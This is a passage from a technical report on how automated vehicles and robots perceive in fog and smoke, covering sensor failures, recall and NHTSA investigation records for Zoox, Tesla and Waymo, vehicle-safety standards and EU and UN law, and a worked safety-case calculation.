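A weather label is also a poor guide to how difficult a drive is for a detector. K-Radar is a dataset of real drives with camera, lidar and radar. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, report that a detector using lidar and radar scored 89.7 out of 100 on K-Radar's foggy drives and 76.8 on those in normal weather. Fog is unlikely to have helped, so the foggy drives probably had easier traffic or thin fog. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) points out that many evaluations use the same weather types for training and testing, so they do not measure performance in unfamiliar weather.

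### Lidar, radar and heat

Fog also weakens lidar signals, because the light must cross the fog twice. At 100 m visibility, an object 15 m away keeps 64 per cent of its contrast for a camera, but a lidar pulse returns from it at 41 per cent of its clear-air strength. Droplets near the sensor also reflect light, and this false return can be stronger than the return from the object.

*Fog-FWL* (Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues, 2026) measured how fog affects lidar returns, using a fog machine in a car park with vehicles 10 to 20 m away. It recorded the full returning signal, whereas ordinary lidars typically report only the two or three strongest returns in each direction. In the hardest fog, where returns had less than 40 per cent of their strength in clear air, the strongest return came from the real object only 11.6 per cent of the time, and the object was among the three strongest 34.9 per cent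 of the time. An ordinary lidar would therefore discard most of the evidence before a detector received it. The 7,527 frames come from only 58 sequences in 8 scenes, so they contain less independent evidence than the total suggests.

Radar copes much better. Its wavelength is about 4 mm, and fog droplets are at most about 0.04 mm across, so the waves pass through with little loss. Trials of robots in smoke point the same way, though smoke is not fog:

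- In *AF-RLIO* (2025), a wheeled robot drove outdoors through smoke. A lidar-based method failed at once and had a position error of 12.8 m, compared with 0.55 to 0.67 m for methods that used radar.
- In *Resilient Decentralized Radar-LiDAR-Inertial Odometry in Challenging Subterranean Environments* (2026), lidar positioning in a tunnel got worse as the smoke thickened, and the combined estimate came to depend mainly on radar.
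- In *LiDAR Teach, Radar Repeat* (2026), a robot used radar to follow a route through dense smoke that it had recorded with lidar on a clear day.

These robots had to work out their own position from fixed surroundings, which is a different task from measuring the distance to a moving pedestrian. In the *AF-RLIO* trial, radar errors made some position estimates less accurate where there was no smoke.

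There is less evidence for thermal cameras, which form images from heat. *Understanding Fire Through Thermal Radiation Fields for Mobile Robots* (2026) describes their use in firefighting, where smoke and flames degrade ordinary cameras and lidar. But *WiSE-OD* (2025) found that detectors for infrared images also lose accuracy under artificial noise and blur, so a thermal camera would not solve the problem of sensor noise.

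Ultrasound may be useful at close range. In *Saranga* (2026), palm-sized flying robots used it to avoid obstacles in fog that cut camera visibility to less than 0.75 m. A similar sensor could check a 1 m clearance rule if the robot could treat every nearby object as a person.

### Do two sensors fail together?

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) gives the usual argument for a second sensor. If two independent systems each fail with probability p, both fail at the same time with probability p².

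Weather can make this calculation wrong even if the sensors do not otherwise affect each other. Suppose each sensor misses 0.1 per cent of pedestrians in clear air and 20 per cent in fog, and 5 per cent of crossings are foggy. Each then misses about 1.1 per cent overall, and squaring that gives an estimate that both will miss the same pedestrian 0.012 per cent of the time. But in fog both miss the same pedestrian 4 per cent of the time, so the true overall rate is 0.2 per cent, about 17 times higher than the estimate.

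*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues that cameras and lidar may make different mistakes in bad weather, such as a camera missing an object while lidar reports one that is not there. Ikeda and colleagues' measurements weaken this argument because lidar also loses real objects in thick fog, so both sensors could miss the same pedestrian.

Park and colleagues separated out the 9 of K-Radar's 58 real drives in which snow, rain or fog completely blocked the camera's view. Two detectors that used only lidar and radar also did worse on those drives. One detector's score fell from 77.0 on drives with a clear view to 59.0, and the other's fell from 68.8 to 38.8. These results suggest that the sensors tend to fail together, although the drives differed in more than weather, so weather may not explain the whole drop.

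With the camera blocked, the two detectors retrained with camera images scored 55.6 and 25.4, worse than with no camera. Park and colleagues' method, which learns to ignore unreliable parts of the image, scored 59.0 and 38.4, about the same as with no camera. It helped more when the weather blocked only part of the view, raising the scores from 78.4 to 82.1 and from 73.0 to 74.5.

Simulation results differ on how much radar helps. In *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026), a system with lidar and a camera scored 33.0 in simulated fog, while one with radar and a camera scored 65.1 in sparse fog. Panwar and colleagues found that adding radar to a camera and lidar raised the score only from 0.655 to 0.663 in their thickest fog, even though they assumed fog does not affect radar. Their radar covered only the area ahead of the vehicle, which may explain part of the difference.

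Radar still looks like the best sensor to pair with a camera in fog, but the benefit depends on how the system combines them. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) add in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* that combining sensors can hide a fault in one of them, so the vehicle still needs a separate fault check. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) found that even neural networks with different sources of data do not necessarily make independent errors, though it did not test camera, lidar and radar together.

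### Agreement within one image

A robot can also compare different parts of a single image. *REDACT* (Kirdwichai, Driskell-Poole and colleagues, 2026) does this on a four-legged robot that uses a depth camera, which records a distance for every pixel, to jump over obstacles. It controls the robot's movements rather than checking a safety rule, but like the crossroad monitor it relies on thresholds from calibration data.

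Its network divides the image into 24 regions and uses each one to predict the same summary of the whole scene. If one region's prediction is too far from the median of the other 23, the network leaves that region out. The threshold for each region is the 99th percentile of its disagreement in about 3,500 clean simulated runs. The table shows the results in simulation at the strongest corruption. Guessing would score 50 per cent in the last column.

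| Corruption | Successful runs without the check | With the check | Corrupted image ranked above a clean one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 96.0% | |
| Hanging vine | 39.0% | 65.7% | 95% |
| Patches of missing depth | 40.0% | 47.6% | 94% |
| Scattered false pixels | 89.9% | 91.2% | 73% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.8% | 93.0% | 51% |

The check works well when corruption affects part of the image. It cannot detect noise spread evenly over the whole image, though this noise did little harm in these tests. Kirdwichai and colleagues acknowledge that the check may miss corruption that shifts all the predictions together. Fog could cause such a shift, and it might do more harm than the noise did.

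If more than 18 regions exceed their thresholds, the network leaves out only the six worst and keeps running. That may be sensible for a robot mid-jump, but a predicate monitor should report "uncertain" when most of its image looks wrong.

On a Unitree Go2 robot, REDACT cleared plain hurdles in all 5 trials and hurdles beside unfamiliar pillars in all 5 trials. Two earlier controllers failed all 5 of their trials with pillars. In a forest, REDACT crossed each of two logs in 7 out of 10 trials. At one log, plants hid part of the view and caused gaps in the depth image.

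This is a success for a system trained only on clean simulated images. But the researchers applied the graded corruptions only in simulation. They also report no hardware trials with the check switched off, so it is unknown how much the check contributed on the real robot. Seven successes in ten trials are consistent with a true success rate from about 35 to 93 per cent.

### Labels in thick fog

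Thick fog also interferes with the instruments used to measure ground truth. In the *LiDAR Teach, Radar Repeat* trial, the researchers could not get reliable reference positions in heavy smoke, so they aligned the two routes by their start and end points and other matched locations. Ikeda and colleagues avoided the problem by recording each scene before they released the fog, which works for parked cars but not for people walking.

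A robot might collect some labels itself. In *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, Rabiee and Biswas (2023) compare estimates from different sensors and different moments, then train a model to predict when perception will be wrong. The method needs no human labelling, and they demonstrated it on real-robot data for stereo distance estimates and positioning. In fog, the method would work only if at least one estimate stayed accurate, such as one from radar or from a later, closer view.

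Dangerous cases in fog are even rarer. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 1 per cent of violations in fog, developers need to test it on about 300 independent violations without a miss. If pedestrians come too close in 2 per cent of crossings, collecting 300 violations would take about 15,000 foggy crossings, or 42 hours of continuous ten-second crossings. Staging the violations with dummies would be much quicker and safer, but the result would depend on how closely the dummies and their movements resembled real pedestrians.

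## What recalls, investigations and operating records show

Recalls and crash investigations show that deployed vehicles have failed to detect poor visibility. Several of the records below concern software that should have detected it, but none describes a predicate monitor.

### A taxi in the smoke

On 20 June 2026, an empty driverless taxi run by Amazon's Zoox reached heavy smoke hiding a fire scene that nobody had marked off with cones. The taxi drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote employee guided it back out, and first responders then placed cones across two of the three lanes. Zoox identified no injuries. Quartz (2026) gives the location as Las Vegas.

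Zoox described the event in a recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the recall covered 105 vehicles running software released since 23 April. The report describes the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke" in certain situations, particularly at emergency scenes. Zoox first strengthened its measures for keeping vehicles away from active fires. On 15 July, 25 days after the event, it released new software to every affected vehicle on public roads.

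According to the report, the update improves an "existing capability" to detect smoke, so the taxi already had some means of recognising it. The public cannot tell why that capability failed. Zoox investigated the cause for more than two weeks, but the space for it on the form is blank. The taxi braked hard, so it eventually reacted to something, which may have been the smoke or an object in the smoke. The report also gives no test results for the new software.

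The smoke interfered with perception, but it was also a sign of the fire. A monitor that measured every clearance perfectly through the smoke might still have let the taxi drive into the emergency scene. To prevent that, the safety rule would need another predicate, such as "there is no emergency scene ahead". Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that a week earlier, the top US vehicle-safety official had criticised a wider problem, a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders.

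### Tesla's degradation detector

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that controls the car, but the driver must supervise and take over when necessary. It relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a degradation detection system, software meant to detect when the cameras cannot see well enough and warn the driver.

NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system on 17 October 2024, after four crashes in which a Tesla using it had entered an area where sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions reduced visibility. In one crash, the car killed a pedestrian. According to the opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), the investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles and would broadly assess whether FSD could detect and respond to reduced visibility.

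On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis. The new opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers about 3.2 million vehicles and focuses on the degradation detector. It reports nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and lists six more recent incidents for review.

In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the detector missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

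A shared camera is dangerous because the main system and the check on it can fail together. But the crashes cannot show how often this happens. There is usually no crash to investigate if the detector misses fog but FSD still tracks the car ahead, and there may be none if FSD loses the car ahead but the driver gets a timely warning. Crash records therefore contain mostly cases in which both failed.

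Tesla began to develop an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the agency. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. Tesla identified no likely benefit in the other six. In March 2026 the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

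NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, names two versions of the detector, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, the agency asks for the size of the training data, the number of examples with fog, glare and dust, the decision threshold, and the counts of correct and incorrect detections. These requests suggest that the detector is a trained classifier. It checks whether the cameras can see, not whether a rule about distance holds, so it is closer to a shift detector than to a predicate monitor.

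The letter also asks how long the system takes to recognise fog or glare after it comes into view, then to alert the driver, and then to disengage. If the system takes one second to recognise fog and another to issue the alert, and the driver takes two seconds to react, a car at 100 km/h travels 111 m before it starts to brake. That is farther than the driver can see in fog with 100 m visibility.

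A timely alert also has to be noticeable. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and the agency wants to know why. It also asks what Tesla did to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real hazards. Any detector with an adjustable threshold has this trade-off between false alarms and missed hazards, but Tesla's figures for it are not public.

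According to NHTSA, the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded the system's abilities, or that they were responsible for intervening. The letter lists fifteen public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and asks whether each is accurate.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company until 23 September to answer eight of the 24 questions, including the one about details of each crash. As of early December 2026, the investigation still appeared to be open, without a recall.

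### Not sensed, sensed too late, or wrong response

A vehicle can fail to detect that conditions have deteriorated, detect it too late, or detect it in time and respond wrongly. Each failure needs a different fix. For example, a more sensitive detector would help a car that fails to detect fog, but not one that detects a hazard and keeps driving.

The clearest example of a wrong response involves water rather than poor visibility. On 20 April 2026, an empty driverless taxi run by Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the taxi detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but kept going. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

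| Case | What the record shows | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Zoox, smoke, June 2026 | Software "may not detect and respond to" smoke; the taxi braked hard only after entering the scene | Not sensed or sensed too late; underlying cause not public |
| Tesla, nine crashes in glare, fog, dust or similar conditions | Detector missed the conditions or warned immediately before the crash | Not sensed or sensed too late; the split between the two is not public |
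| Waymo, flooded road, April 2026 | Taxi detected the water but only slowed down | Sensed, but wrong response |

Even when the type of failure is clear, it may not be clear which component caused it. Only the car's internal data could show whether the images, the classifier or its threshold was at fault.

These cases are good evidence that automated vehicles can drive into conditions they fail to recognise. None of the records shows that a program misestimated a safety margin, and it is unclear whether the vehicles run such programs. The records also provide no estimate of a predicate monitor's rate of false safe verdicts.

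### Slowing down, staying away and suspending service

Operators can also reduce the risk by changing where, when and how their vehicles drive. Waymo's *A fog blog* (2021) describes three measures for fog. The vehicles carry radar, which works through fog and mist. They keep their sensors clear with water-repellent films, puffs of air and wipers. They also leave more space behind the vehicle in front, which gives them more time if they detect a hazard late.

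Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) says the company's system handles rain, fog and sandstorms. The claim is plausible because the system uses several kinds of sensor, but it is a company's description of its own product. A safety engineer would need to know the visibility in metres, how many miles the system drove at that visibility, and how often it missed something.

After the April flood, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. The Miami Herald reports that the vehicles can drive in heavy rain, but that Waymo may pause service when rain is intense or flash floods are possible.

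Despite these restrictions, which Waymo had introduced a month earlier, another empty taxi entered a flooded road in Atlanta in May 2026 and stayed there for about an hour. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo then paused service in Atlanta, and in Dallas and Houston ahead of forecast storms. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* says the company would check weather and road conditions before resuming.

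Heavy rain flooded streets in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 November 2026. Waymo had tracked the approaching storm and reduced its fleet, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an entry in an incident registry. It suspended service at about 11 a.m., but one taxi blocked a flooded junction and another broke down. Five days later, with more storms forecast, Waymo paused service before they arrived, as ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports.

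Suspending service in this way enforces the operational design domain from outside the vehicle, using forecasts and human judgement. It doesn't depend on the cameras, so it works even when they are blinded. But it stops many trips that would have been safe, and a regional forecast can miss local fog and would not predict smoke from a burning building. To detect smoke, operators would need another source, such as fire service reports or vehicles that can recognise it themselves.

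Remote staff are a further safeguard. In the Zoox case, a remote employee helped the taxi leave the fire scene, but only after it had driven in. Remote staff can also be overwhelmed. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many traffic signals went dark that Waymo's remote staff could not keep up and some taxis stalled, according to Particle.news' *Waymo Pauses San Francisco Robotaxis During Flash Flood Warning, Resumes Service*.

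Neither account attributes the trouble to compressed or delayed video, so they do not show how often poor video misleads remote staff. To tell whether poor video contributed, an investigator would need the video as the employee received it and the time each frame arrived, because the vehicle's own recording could look clear even if the employee had seen a blurred or frozen picture.

### Missing miles and missing reports

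The crash rate for FSD in fog or glare depends on how many miles vehicles drove with it in those conditions. Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles doesn't give that rate, because most of the vehicles were probably not using FSD in fog or glare at any given time. In its July letter, the agency asks Tesla for monthly mileage by vehicle model and driving mode, but not by visibility.

The agency defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear and that stop the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. This makes a rate harder to calculate, because a drive through fog in which FSD classified everything correctly would not count. General rain and darkness may not count either, because wipers and headlights can deal with them. The investigation is therefore unlikely to reveal much about sensor noise at night.

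Zoox reports that its review found only one event of this kind, but the recall report does not include the number of times its taxis had encountered heavy smoke. One failure in ten encounters would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from 0.3 to 45 per cent, while one in 1,000 would lower the upper limit to about 0.6 per cent.

Some crashes may be missing from the count. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Reports can also arrive late. Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 seven months after it happened. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) opened an audit of Tesla's crash reporting after the agency found many reports of crashes from several months or more earlier.

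NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists no owner complaints for the engineering analysis, so complaints did not fill the gap. This is not surprising, because a missed warning, like most false safe verdicts, usually goes unnoticed. If the degradation detector missed fog on 10,000 drives and one in 1,000 of those ended in a crash, the public record would contain at most ten cases.

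Published crash reports may also omit the details that would explain a failure. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons from the reports. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, raise the same concern about redacted federal records. No public information links these crashes to poor visibility, but the redactions would prevent an outside researcher from identifying a visibility failure if there had been one.

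The most useful evidence the agency has requested is the degradation detector's counts of correct detections, missed detections and false alarms. They would show how well the detector performed on Tesla's data, including cases that never led to a crash. But Tesla may ask the agency to keep its answers confidential. Even if the counts were published, they would describe performance on Tesla's test set, where fog may be more or less common, and thicker or thinner, than where its customers drive.

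## What standards and safety cases for road vehicles require

Vehicle law and safety standards are meant to make developers find a fog detector's mistakes before a crash. In the European Union, the law requires a manufacturer to get approval for a driverless vehicle's automated driving system before selling the vehicle. ISO and UL standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory, although a manufacturer that ignored them might struggle to defend itself after an accident.

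The EU rules and the main standards both require developers to deal with fog, but neither sets an acceptable rate of false "safe" verdicts, so developers must propose a rate and justify it.

### Fog as a triggering condition

Traditional vehicle-safety engineering concentrates on faults, such as a broken wire or a crashed computer. But a camera with no fault can deliver a pale image of a foggy street, and the vehicle may then drive at a pedestrian. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers dangers like this, where a system works as designed but its specification is incomplete or its performance is inadequate for the situation.

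A triggering condition is a circumstance in which a weakness in the system leads to danger. For example, a clearance monitor's network might overestimate distance when contrast is low, and the triggering condition might be fog with less than 150 m visibility. The developer has to identify such conditions, assess the harm, improve the system or restrict its use, and then test whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer must also search for triggering conditions that nobody has listed yet, including ones less obvious than fog, such as a compression setting that shifts clearance estimates by 30 cm.

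The standard also distinguishes poor performance, such as a network misjudging clearance in smoke, from poor specification, such as a safety rule that ignores emergency scenes. The Zoox taxi's safety rule may have ignored such scenes.

ISO 21448 leaves the acceptable failure rate to the developer, who must justify it. The 2022 edition is still current, though ISO listed a second edition as a working draft in July 2026.

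To restrict a vehicle's use in fog, a developer has to describe the fog. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (ISO 34503, 2023) provides common categories for describing an operational design domain (ODD), including its weather. This should help developers, test operators and regulators compare ODDs, but a category such as "fog" still needs a visibility limit in metres.

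ISO 34503 does not define tests or monitoring requirements for the conditions it describes. This leaves a gap because the vehicle has to estimate whether a condition such as "visibility is at least 300 m" holds, and it can wrongly conclude that it is still inside its operational design domain (ODD).

Weather categories also don't cover some nuisances. An ageing sensor or a low video bit rate can degrade a vehicle's images even in clear daylight, well within its ODD. The developer has to address these elsewhere in the safety case.

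### Standards for the learned component

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement than a full international standard. Developers use it to turn safety requirements for the whole vehicle into requirements for the AI component and its data, and to plan how they will monitor the component after release.

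Suppose the vehicle must stay at least 1 m from pedestrians. The developer might allow the network to overestimate clearance by more than 0.40 m in at most 10 per cent of crossings, with the limit applied separately to visibilities of 100 to 300 m and above 300 m. The developer would then need labelled crossings in both ranges. The specification therefore supports calibrating for each condition, but the developer chooses the 0.40 m and the 10 per cent.

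UL 4600, a US standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, covers the whole safety case. It lists topics that the argument must address, including how the vehicle recognises that it has left its ODD, how well it perceives its surroundings in poor conditions, and whether its training data are adequate. It sets no pass mark for any of these topics, but it does require safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would show if a claim in the safety case is false. For a predicate monitor, one indicator could be the number of false "safe" verdicts that reviewers find per 1,000 recorded foggy crossings. This requirement is valuable because it makes the developer decide in advance what evidence would count against the monitor.

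A newer ISO document, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (ISO/TS 5083, 2025), also describes how to structure a safety case. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems*, it gives guidance on level 3 and level 4 systems. A level 3 system may ask a person to take over, while a level 4 system handles its own fallback within its ODD. The document does not apply to systems already in operation or under development when it was published.

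### What EU law requires

The main binding text is *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*. It covers driverless passenger and goods vehicles that operate in a predefined area, travel a fixed route or park themselves.

The vehicle must recognise the conditions of its ODD, and the regulation lists fog and mist among them. It must detect when a condition no longer holds and be able to anticipate leaving the ODD. At the boundary, it must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, stopping in the safest place that the traffic and the road allow. It may set off again only after its own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause of the stop has gone.

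The law's definition of operational safety refers to missed detections and fog, so it covers a monitor that wrongly reports "safe" in fog. The manufacturer must document how the vehicle stays safe when weather affects its performance. It must also list every variable the system senses, with its working range. For a camera, a brightness range of 0 to 255 would be almost useless to an inspector, because foggy images stay within it. Ranges for visibility, camera gain and compression quality would be much more informative.

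The regulation does set some numbers:

| Subject | Number in the EU regulation | Freedom to depart from it |
|---|---|---|
| Braking in a minimal risk manoeuvre | Aim for no more than 4.0 m/s² | Harder braking allowed after a severe failure |
| Unobstructed pedestrian crossing at up to 5 km/h | Avoid a collision at vehicle speeds up to 60 km/h | Allowed with documented evidence of safety |
| Road user cutting in, closing speed 60 km/h, occupants belted | Avoid a collision if at least 1.64 s away | Allowed with documented evidence of safety |
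| Overall risk | 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, as an indication | Other measures allowed |
| Visibility at which the vehicle must stop | None | Manufacturer sets the ODD |
| False safe verdicts | None | Manufacturer makes the argument |

The cut-in requirement applies "independently of environmental conditions", so a manufacturer cannot excuse a collision by citing the weather alone. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, the gap shrinks by 27 m in 1.64 seconds, and fog with 50 m visibility leaves about 19 per cent of the contrast at that distance. But the requirement covers only road users who were visible for at least 0.72 seconds before they cut in, and the regulation's definitions do not make clear whether a person hidden by fog counts as visible.

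The approval authority checks the safety argument by sampling it. It must also test some situations difficult for perception, such as hard-to-detect objects and the approach to an ODD boundary. These tests could expose a poor fog detector, but a few track tests cannot show that its failure rate is low.

Vehicles have to record 17 kinds of event, including collisions, emergency manoeuvres and minimal risk manoeuvres, with the reason where appropriate. An inspector could therefore count how often a vehicle stopped because of fog. But if the monitor wrongly gave a safe verdict and no collision followed, the vehicle might not record any event.

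The EU had limited driverless vehicles approved under its small-series scheme to 1,500 registrations per type per year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March 2026 to open the way to unlimited numbers, but only for automated valet parking. It did not change the general requirements for recognising fog.

The amendment also allows a self-parking car to continue if it appears to have left its ODD, for example because of a brief positioning error, but then confirms that it is still inside. The same approach would suit visibility readings that flicker around a limit, but a vehicle that kept driving while it waited for confirmation could already be in real fog.

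### The UN rules are not yet binding

In June 2026, a UN vehicle forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The regulations are two parallel texts with different legal effects.

UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified them of the draft on 30 July 2026, and it will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. The regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026, and the earliest it is likely to take effect is the end of January 2027.

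The other text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, takes effect only through national law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each participating country is expected to start adopting all or part of it, but may decide that it cannot and give its reasons. So the June vote did not create a new legal duty for robotaxi companies in the United States.

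A co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the texts rely more on safety management, safety cases and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. This makes sense for a learned monitor, because no fixed set of tests could cover every image it will receive. But it makes the outcome depend on how well the authority can judge a statistical argument. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) shows that a guidance document on evidence and interpretation was still a draft in mid-2026.

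The UN texts use the term "mitigated risk condition" for the state a vehicle should reach when it cannot continue. Under draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs, the requirements specify when a vehicle must reach this state, but not how. The vehicle could stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder, leave the motorway or drive to the nearest parking space. In fog, stopping in the lane requires little perception but leaves the vehicle where others may hit it. A parking space is safer, but the vehicle has to drive there using the same degraded perception that prevented it from continuing its trip.

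The duty to recognise fog is weaker when a human driver is responsible. United Nations rules for driver assistance allow for a system being unable to recognise some environmental conditions, because the driver must stay in control. Tesla's FSD counts as driver assistance because it is supervised, though the US does not apply the UN rules.

### Where a shift detector fits in a safety case

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews how shift detectors can support safety cases at each stage of a system's life. Most usefully, it distinguishes three gaps: the vehicle may be outside its ODD, it may be inside the ODD but in conditions that the training data barely cover, or the training data may cover the conditions but the network has learned them badly.

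One example is a network that recognises traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain (ODD) of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but may appear in too few training images for the network to learn it. The developers' training method may also prevent the network from learning a sign.

If the operational design domain (ODD) requires 300 m visibility, fog that cuts visibility to 50 m is outside it, and a visibility sensor could detect this. Fog with 350 m visibility is inside the ODD, but the clearance estimates may be poor if the developers collected few images in such fog. A visibility sensor would raise no alarm in that case, whereas a shift detector might detect that the images are unusual. If the developers collected plenty of these images and the network still misplaces pedestrians, neither check would necessarily raise an alarm, and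 only labelled tests would reveal the problem.

Hodge and colleagues also argue that a safety case must remain valid throughout a system's life. The system should keep checking the assumptions behind the case and log any violation, and developers should decide in advance how to respond to alerts. For a monitor in fog, this means someone must be responsible for changing the calibration or the ODD when alerts show that fog is more common than expected.

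The review is more convincing about where shift detectors belong than about how much safety they add. Ferreira and colleagues recommend judging a monitor by how many wrong predictions it catches, and a safety case should do the same. The percentage of foggy images a detector recognises, even if it is 95 per cent, does not measure how often the monitor gives a false safe verdict.

The review also treats fog as a covariate shift, in which the images change but the relation between an image and its correct label does not. As with compression, that assumption may fail, because a hazy pedestrian in fog can be much closer than an equally hazy one in clear air.

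### A small safety argument

In the University of York's guide to safety cases for autonomous systems, developers define and validate a "safe operating concept" before they assure the detailed safety requirements. The much smaller example below uses invented rates for an invented driverless shuttle on a fixed route. The shuttle carries a learned monitor for the rule "clearance is at least 1 m" and a separate fog detector.

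| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In fog, at most 50 crossings per million contain a false safe verdict without a fog warning |
| Assumptions | 5 per cent of crossings are foggy; fog warnings arrive before the crossing; the fog in the tests resembles the fog on the route |
| Evidence | A year of visibility records from the route, and labelled foggy crossings on which both programs ran |
| Fallback | After a fog warning, the shuttle ignores "safe" verdicts, slows to walking pace and stops for anything its radar detects within 5 m |

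The claim deliberately excludes false safe verdicts in clear weather, which need their own limit, and failures of the fallback. If the radar missed pedestrians, the shuttle could hit someone even after a correct fog warning.

Suppose the monitor gives a false safe verdict in 1 per cent of foggy crossings, and the fog detector misses the fog in 5 per cent of them. Multiplying the rates gives

0.05 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.000025

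or 25 crossings per million. This is half the permitted 50, so the claim appears to hold.

The multiplication is valid only if the fog detector misses fog no more often when the monitor is wrong than when it is right. The third factor should be the detector's miss rate *among foggy crossings with a false safe verdict*, and that rate may be much higher than 5 per cent.

Drifting fog could cause this. A small patch might hide a pedestrian but leave most of the image clear, so that both programs fail. Suppose one foggy crossing in ten has patchy fog of this kind:

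| Type of fog | Share of foggy crossings | False safe verdict | Fog detector misses the fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 90% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Patchy | 10% | 9.1% | 41% |
| All fog | 100% | 1% | 5% |

The bottom row contains the same rates as before, but the two failures now occur together in 0.374 per cent of foggy crossings instead of 0.05 per cent, even if they are independent within each type of fog. The detector misses the fog in 37 per cent of the crossings where the monitor is wrong.

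| Relation between the two failures | Unwarned false safe verdicts per million crossings |
|---|---|
| They never coincide | 0 |
| They are independent | 25 |
| They cluster in patchy fog | 187 |
| The detector misses the fog whenever the monitor is wrong | 500 |

All four rows are consistent with a 1 per cent false safe rate and a 5 per cent miss rate, yet the result ranges from zero to ten times the permitted number. Joint tests would narrow this range, but measuring each rate more precisely on its own would not.

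The internal-signal check's poor results on noisy runway images showed that this is a real concern when both programs use the same camera. A roadside visibility sensor would share fewer causes of failure with the monitor, though it could also miss a small patch of fog.

If the developer cannot test the monitor and detector together, it can cautiously assume that the detector misses the fog whenever the monitor is wrong. The monitor would then need a false safe rate of 0.1 per cent in fog, one tenth of the rate in the example. This target is demanding, but it does not rely on the unproven assumption that the two fail independently.

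### Three thousand foggy trials

With 50,000 foggy crossings in every million, the claim allows both programs to fail together in up to 1 foggy crossing in 1,000. The rule of three gives the number of successful trials that would support this.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still consistent with the result at 95 per cent confidence. For small rates, it is approximately

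*p* = 3/*n*

Zero failures in 3,000 foggy trials support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A single failure raises that limit to about 1 in 630, and the developer would need roughly 4,700 trials in total, with no further failures, to support 1 in 1,000 again.

This is a strict test. If the two failures were independent, the joint failure rate would be 1 in 2,000, well below the limit, but the shuttle would still have only a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a joint failure. To pass reliably, the developer needs a much safer system or many more trials.

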